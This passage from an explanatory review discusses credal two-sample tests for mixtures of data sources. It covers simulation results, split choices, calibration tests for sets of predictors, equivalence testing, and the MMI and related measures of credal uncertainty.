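Chau and colleagues repeated the experiments with five and ten sources per credal set. With more sources, there are more weights to estimate and the Bonferroni correction is stricter, so the error rates took larger samples to settle. The equality test was the slowest. With ten sources on each side, the level for equality is 0.0025, and at that level a test with 500 shuffles can reject only if the original estimate is larger than every shuffled one. An analyst with many sources therefore needs more shuffles as well as more records.

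They also tried splits that leave more records for testing. With β = 0.2, the error rate settled once each source had about 4,000 records. With β = 0.1, it had still not settled at 7,500 records per source, although Theorem 5 applies to any β above zero.

The split rule explains the difference. At 4,000 records, β = 0.2 gives a ratio n_t/n_e of about 0.20. At 7,500 records, β = 0.1 gives about 0.42, hardly lower than the 0.47 at 3,000. Reaching 0.20 with β = 0.1 would take nearly ten million fitting records from each source. In practice, β = 0.1 behaves much like an even split, and an analyst relying on the theorem alone would have had no reason to avoid it.

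Chau and colleagues recommend β = 1/4 because it had the most power among the settings that controlled false rejections. The recommendation is based on simulations, mainly with three sources, and the theory does not single out this value. An analyst with ten hospitals and a few hundred patients at each cannot be sure that the error rate will be near 0.05, and a larger β may be safer. The paper does not give a method for choosing the split from the data, leaving that to future work.

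Another experiment examined double-dipping, which means using the same records for fitting and testing. MMDQ can do this for the reason given above, but double-dipping is harder to justify in a permutation test. Shuffling treats the X records and the redrawn Y records as independent, but fitting the weights to the same X records tends to make the two samples more alike than independent samples would be. Theorem 5 does not cover permutation tests with double-dipping, so good error rates in one simulated setting would not guarantee them in another.

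In a further simulation, Chau and colleagues found that the tests tolerate linearly dependent sources. This is useful in practice because two hospitals that serve similar patients may have nearly the same distribution, and the analyst cannot easily check whether they do.

The last experiments use MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Each digit serves as a source, so one credal set might contain all mixtures of 1s, 3s and 7s. If the other set is built from 1s, 3s and 9s, the two overlap, since both contain every mixture of 1s and 3s. If it is built from 0s, 2s and 9s, they share no distributions. On their poster, Chau and colleagues report that adaptive splitting gave valid tests here too. The result extends the evidence from ten-dimensional Gaussians to images with hundreds of pixels. The images are real, but the mixtures are still artificial, and the experimenters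 know exactly which sources the two sets share.

### No real hospitals and no comparison with pooling

Constructed data are suited to measuring error rates, because in a real study nobody knows whether the null hypothesis is true. But they cannot show whether the null hypotheses suit real problems. In the simulations, X is either an exact mixture of the Y sources or clearly not one. A real national population is unlikely to be an exact mixture of a few hospitals' patients, and with enough records the specification test would reject the null hypothesis even if the mismatch were too small to matter. The paper does not study real sources of this kind, so the insulin example is only an illustration.

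The experiments also omit the method that the tests are meant to replace, which is to pool the sources with equal weights and run an ordinary two-sample test. When the three weights in the specification experiment are drawn uniformly, their squared distance from equal weights averages 1/6. The source means are random points on a sphere of radius 1, so the mean of the equal-weight pool typically lies about 0.4 from the mean of X. If each Gaussian has a variance of 1, then 3,000 records are enough to estimate a mean to within about 0.02 in each dimension. An ordinary test would therefore usually reject, even though X is a mixture of the Y sources.

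This suggests that the credal test would make far fewer false rejections than pooling in the setting it was designed for. But pooling could have more power if equal weights happen to be about right, because the analyst can test with all 3,000 records from X, instead of 368 under the recommended split. The simulations do not measure how much power the analyst would lose in that case by using the credal test to protect against badly chosen weights.

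## What the tests can and cannot do for reliable machine learning

Chau and colleagues propose several uses for the tests in machine learning. All four tests need a sample of records from every source, so each use is practical only where such samples exist.

### Checking a model in a new setting

Developers often train a model on data from several hospitals and then use it in another. Machine-learning researchers call this domain generalisation, and each hospital is a domain. Some researchers, including Singh, Muandet and co-authors in 2024, use a credal set to represent what they don't know about the new domain.

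If the new hospital's joint distribution of images and diagnoses is a mixture of the training hospitals' distributions, the model's expected error there is the same mixture of its errors at the training hospitals. A model that misclassifies 4%, 6% and 15% of cases at three training hospitals would therefore have an expected error between 4% and 15% at the new one, whatever the mixture weights. If the new hospital's distribution lies outside the credal set, the expected error may fall outside this range.

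Once the new hospital has supplied some data, the specification test can check whether the hospital's distribution lies in the credal set. The sample has to include diagnoses as well as images. Unlabelled images are easier to get, but a test on images alone would miss a change in how doctors diagnose them. A rejection doesn't prove that the model fails, because the new images may differ in a way that doesn't affect its errors.

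Early in deployment, the developers have little data. If the new hospital has supplied 100 labelled cases, the recommended split leaves about 25 for the final comparison. With so few cases, the test will detect only large differences, so failing to reject gives little reassurance.

Chau and colleagues also suggest using the specification test for mixture models outside machine learning. A geologist, for example, could test whether river sediment is a blend of material from known upstream sites. Older tests usually assume a formula for each component's distribution, but the geologist would only need samples from each site.

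### Ranking and reconciling groups of sources

The inclusion test's ranking of nested sets agrees with any monotone measure of uncertainty, one that never scores a set lower than a set it contains. Researchers generally want uncertainty measures to be monotone.

Nested sets may be rare in practice, since the patient distributions of hospitals in one country are unlikely to be exact mixtures of those in another. If one list of sources is simply part of a longer list, the sets are nested by construction, so no test is needed. The test is more useful when, for example, regional registries pool patients from the same hospitals in unknown proportions. To conclude that the registries' set is strictly smaller, the analyst must also reject the opposite inclusion, since otherwise the two sets could be equal.

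Two research groups with conflicting results from different sites could use the plausibility test to check whether any weighting of the sites reconciles them.

### Why the tests do not suit a classifier's predictions

Many credal sets in machine learning come from models' predictions rather than from separate datasets. Suppose five neural networks estimate the chance of cancer from a photograph of a mole, and their estimates range from 20% to 60%. The credal set for that photograph is the whole range. To test whether it contains the true chance, an analyst would need biopsy results from many patients with exactly the same photograph, but usually there is only one patient with one result.

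Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the credal two-sample tests in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*. They call a set of predictors valid if, for every input, some mixture of the predictions equals the true label distribution. They cannot test validity directly, so they test calibration, a weaker condition. A predictor is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives the same probabilities, the labels occur with those frequencies. For example, of the moles to which it gives a 30% chance of being cancerous, 30% should be cancerous.

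The true label distribution is always calibrated, so if no mixture of the networks is calibrated, the set does not contain the true distribution and is not valid. But a calibrated mixture does not prove that the set is valid. If half of all patients certainly have a disease and the other half certainly do not, a predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance is calibrated but wrong about every patient.

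An earlier test by Mortier and co-authors looked for one set of weights that worked for all inputs. Jürgens and colleagues let the weights vary with the input. An invented example shows why this matters:

| Type of photograph | True chance of cancer | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic camera | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Phone | 70% | 30% | 70% |

Using network 1 for clinic photographs and network 2 for phone photographs gives the true chances. Any fixed weighting of the two networks gives predictions that differ by 10 percentage points between the two types of photograph, but the true chances differ by 50, so no fixed weighting is calibrated.

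Their procedure trains a small neural network to choose the weights, using data kept separate from the test data. The training combines a penalty for calibration error with a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The analyst then draws many sets of artificial labels from the combined predictions, which are calibrated for these labels by construction, and measures the calibration error on each set. The test rejects if the error on the real labels exceeds 95% of the errors on the artificial ones.

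Jürgens and colleagues ran simulations with 400 inputs for fitting and 400 for testing. Their test's false rejection rate was generally close to the permitted level, whereas the earlier test rejected too rarely. In some two-class simulations the new test rejected too often, because weights learned on one dataset did not fit the other perfectly. Errors in the fitted weights cause the same problem in the credal tests.

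In the February 2025 preprint, they also tested sets of ten predictions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They combined two network designs, three ways of producing the predictions and two measures of calibration error, which makes 12 cases per collection. The test rejected calibration in 4 cases on CIFAR-10 and 8 on CIFAR-100.

The decision often depended on the measure. On CIFAR-100, the test rejected in all six cases with the squared-error measure but in only two with the log-loss measure. For one ensemble, the two measures gave p-values of 0.000 and 1.000. Using equal weights instead of the varying, learned weights changed none of the 24 decisions on these images.

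### What happens when the analyst adds a source

Even with ample samples from every source, adding a new source either leaves a credal set unchanged or enlarges it, so the extra evidence can increase epistemic uncertainty but never reduce it. Chau and colleagues describe this as a paradox and note that a single outlying source can stretch the set.

In the three-outcome example, no mixture of the two Chinese hospitals could match the German survey X′ = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), because both had high insulin in only 20% of patients. If the analyst adds a clinic for insulin resistance with the distribution (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), equal weights on the three Chinese sources give exactly X′, so the null hypothesis of the specification test changes from false to true.

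The clinic also affects the plausibility test. If Germany's sources are X′ and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the two countries' sets are disjoint before the clinic joins, and the German set lies entirely inside the Chinese one afterwards. Adding sources can make disjoint sets overlap, but never the reverse. An analyst who wanted to avoid finding a difference could therefore keep adding unusual sources, which is a good reason to settle the list before looking at the results.

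Chau and colleagues advise analysts to judge the quality of each source, using software that detects outlying distributions if necessary, and to consider whether a source with very few records belongs in the set. This brings back some of the subjective judgement that the tests were meant to avoid. Removing a clinic because it has few records, for example, gives it a weight of zero, although its patients are part of the population.

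Information about the weights, where it exists, would be a better remedy. If the analyst knew that the clinic treats at most 10% of the relevant patients, no Chinese mixture could have more than 26% of patients with high insulin, and both German sources would again fall outside the Chinese credal set. However, the published tests allow every weighting, and Chau and colleagues leave other ways of constructing credal sets to future work.

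A set of mixtures can also be too small. Hospital patients are less healthy than the general public, so a national distribution may lie outside the set that the hospitals generate. Suppose the true distribution in both countries is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Without the clinic, no German mixture equals a Chinese one, so the plausibility test would correctly reject even though the two national populations are identical. A rejection therefore rules out a match only between mixtures of the observed sources.

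### Testing for agreement

A failure to reject plausibility is only weak evidence that the two sides agree. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, address this problem for two ordinary distributions by reversing the hypotheses:

H₀: MMD(P, Q) ≥ θ, against H₁: MMD(P, Q) < θ.

An equivalence test starts from the null hypothesis that two distributions differ by at least a margin θ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence that the distributions are similar, and the test's level limits the risk of wrongly declaring them similar. Liu and Gandy point out that none of the credal tests has this form.

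One version of the test resamples each dataset to estimate how far a sample typically lies from its own population. The populations count as similar only if the measured MMD, plus an allowance for both sampling errors, is below the threshold θ. Another version uses a normal approximation and has more power, but it can produce too many false findings of similarity when θ is small. In an experiment on handwritten 1s with some 3s mixed in, only the resampling version controlled this error.

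Choosing the equivalence margin θ is difficult. Liu and Gandy suggest setting it so that two identical populations would pass the test with a chosen probability, such as 80%. Smaller samples require a wider margin, so an analyst with little data could declare two populations equivalent within a margin too wide to be useful.

Their approach could be extended to credal sets, although neither paper does this. The analyst would fit the weights on the estimation sample and then run an equivalence test between X and the fitted mixture. If X is at least θ away from every Y mixture, it is at least θ away from the fitted one, however poor the fit. Poorly fitted weights would reduce power but would not cause false findings of agreement, and the test sample would not have to be small relative to the estimation sample. Doing this for each X source could provide positive evidence that one set lies nearly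 inside another, which the inclusion test cannot provide.

### From comparing uncertainty to measuring it

*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025), a later paper that shares two authors with *Credal two-sample tests*, develops a numerical measure. It starts from an event's lower and upper probabilities, which are the smallest and largest probabilities that any distribution in the credal set gives the event.

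Lower probabilities need not add up to one, so the new metrics replace the ordinary averages in distances such as MMD with a Choquet integral, a generalised average that still works in that case. Maximum Mean Imprecision, or MMI, is the distance between a credal set's upper and lower probabilities. In its simplest form, which uses total variation distance, it is the largest gap for any event:

MMI = max over events A of [upper probability of A − lower probability of A].

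Across the original two Chinese hospitals, the probability of low insulin ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. No other event has a wider gap, so the MMI is 0.4. Adding the insulin-resistance clinic raises the MMI to 0.6, because the probability of high insulin now ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. The German set with sources (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) has an MMI of 0.2. Neither this set nor the Chinese one contains the other, so the inclusion test cannot rank them, but they can be ranked by MMI.

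MMI is monotone, unlike the popular entropy difference, which subtracts the lowest entropy in the set from the highest. Computing MMI event by event is slow because K classes form 2^K events, so the paper gives a quick upper bound, 1 minus the sum of the classes' lower probabilities. The bound can be loose. For the sources (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0, 0.5), it is 1, while the MMI is 0.5.

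Chau and colleagues evaluated MMI in selective classification, in which a model declines to classify the inputs it is least certain about. If the uncertainty measure is informative, accuracy on the remaining inputs should rise as the model declines more inputs. They used ten predictors for each of two tabular datasets and both CIFAR datasets. MMI and its bound outperformed entropy difference and almost matched the generalised Hartley measure, a well-regarded alternative that also becomes slow with many classes. With 100 classes, where they considered exact computation impractical, the bound still outperformed entropy difference.

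These experiments use probabilities that the classifiers output directly. The paper gives no general method for estimating the new metrics from samples, so an analyst with hospital records cannot simply replace a credal test with MMI.

González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, object that different credal sets can have the same lower and upper probabilities. For example, compare these two sets of sources:

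- (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5)
- (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5)

Each outcome has a probability between 0.2 and 0.5 in both credal sets, so both have an MMI of 0.3. The sets still differ, and the equality test would distinguish them with enough data.

González-García and colleagues, who include Muandet, propose a new measure: half the largest distance between any two members of the set. They prove that with total variation distance this is exactly half the MMI, so it also gives the two example sets the same value, 0.15. The objection therefore still applies to the measure in this form, but it is much faster to compute. The largest distance always occurs between two sources, so ten predictors require only 45 comparisons, even with 100 classes. The same comparisons also give the exact MMI.

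On 59 datasets with at most ten classes, the new measure took 0.004 seconds on average, compared with 8.7 seconds for the generalised Hartley measure. The two measures had almost the same average area under the accuracy curve, at 86.8 and 87.1 respectively, while entropy difference scored 79.5.

The largest distance between any two sources could also be useful for hospital data. If the distance is MMD, an analyst could estimate the largest one by comparing samples from each pair of hospitals. González-García and colleagues leave kernel versions to future work. The measure, like the credal set, would be sensitive to a single outlying source.

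### Sets and second-order distributions compared

None of this shows that credal sets work better than second-order distributions in practice. Wang and colleagues compared the two using several predictions from the same neural network or ensemble. They represented these predictions as a second-order distribution with equal weight on each, and as a credal set containing every distribution whose class probabilities lay within the range of the predictions. This set contains all mixtures of the predictions and usually other distributions too, so it differs from the credal sets in the two-sample tests.

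They applied three uncertainty measures to each representation, with six kinds of model and ten runs of each. The two tasks were selective prediction and recognising images unlike the training data, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a model trained on CIFAR-10. Higher scores are better, and a score of 0.5 on the second task is no better than chance.

| Representation | Measure | Selective prediction on CIFAR-10 | Recognising house numbers |
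|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Wasserstein distance | 0.9823 | 0.8174 |
| Distribution | Label-wise variance | 0.9815 | 0.7694 |
| Distribution | Mutual information | 0.9807 | 0.7657 |
| Credal set | Generalised Hartley | 0.9822 | 0.8303 |
| Credal set | MMI | 0.9819 | 0.8038 |
| Credal set | Entropy difference | 0.9764 | 0.7797 |

For recognising house numbers, the best credal measure beat the best distribution-based measure by about 0.013. Within each type, the best and worst measures differed by about 0.05, so the choice of measure mattered more than whether it used a set or a distribution. Across the main benchmarks, the generalised Hartley measure did best at recognising unfamiliar images, and Wasserstein distance ranked highest in selective prediction, though the differences there were small.

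MMI again came close to generalised Hartley in selective prediction but did worse on unfamiliar images. When those images showed clothing, MMI ranked fifth of the six measures.

Second-order distributions with equal weights therefore performed about as well as credal sets, even though equal weights do not distinguish ignorance from indifference. In both tasks a measure only has to rank inputs by certainty, which may not require that distinction. An analyst comparing two countries has to decide whether a difference depends on the unknown weights, and these benchmarks do not test that.
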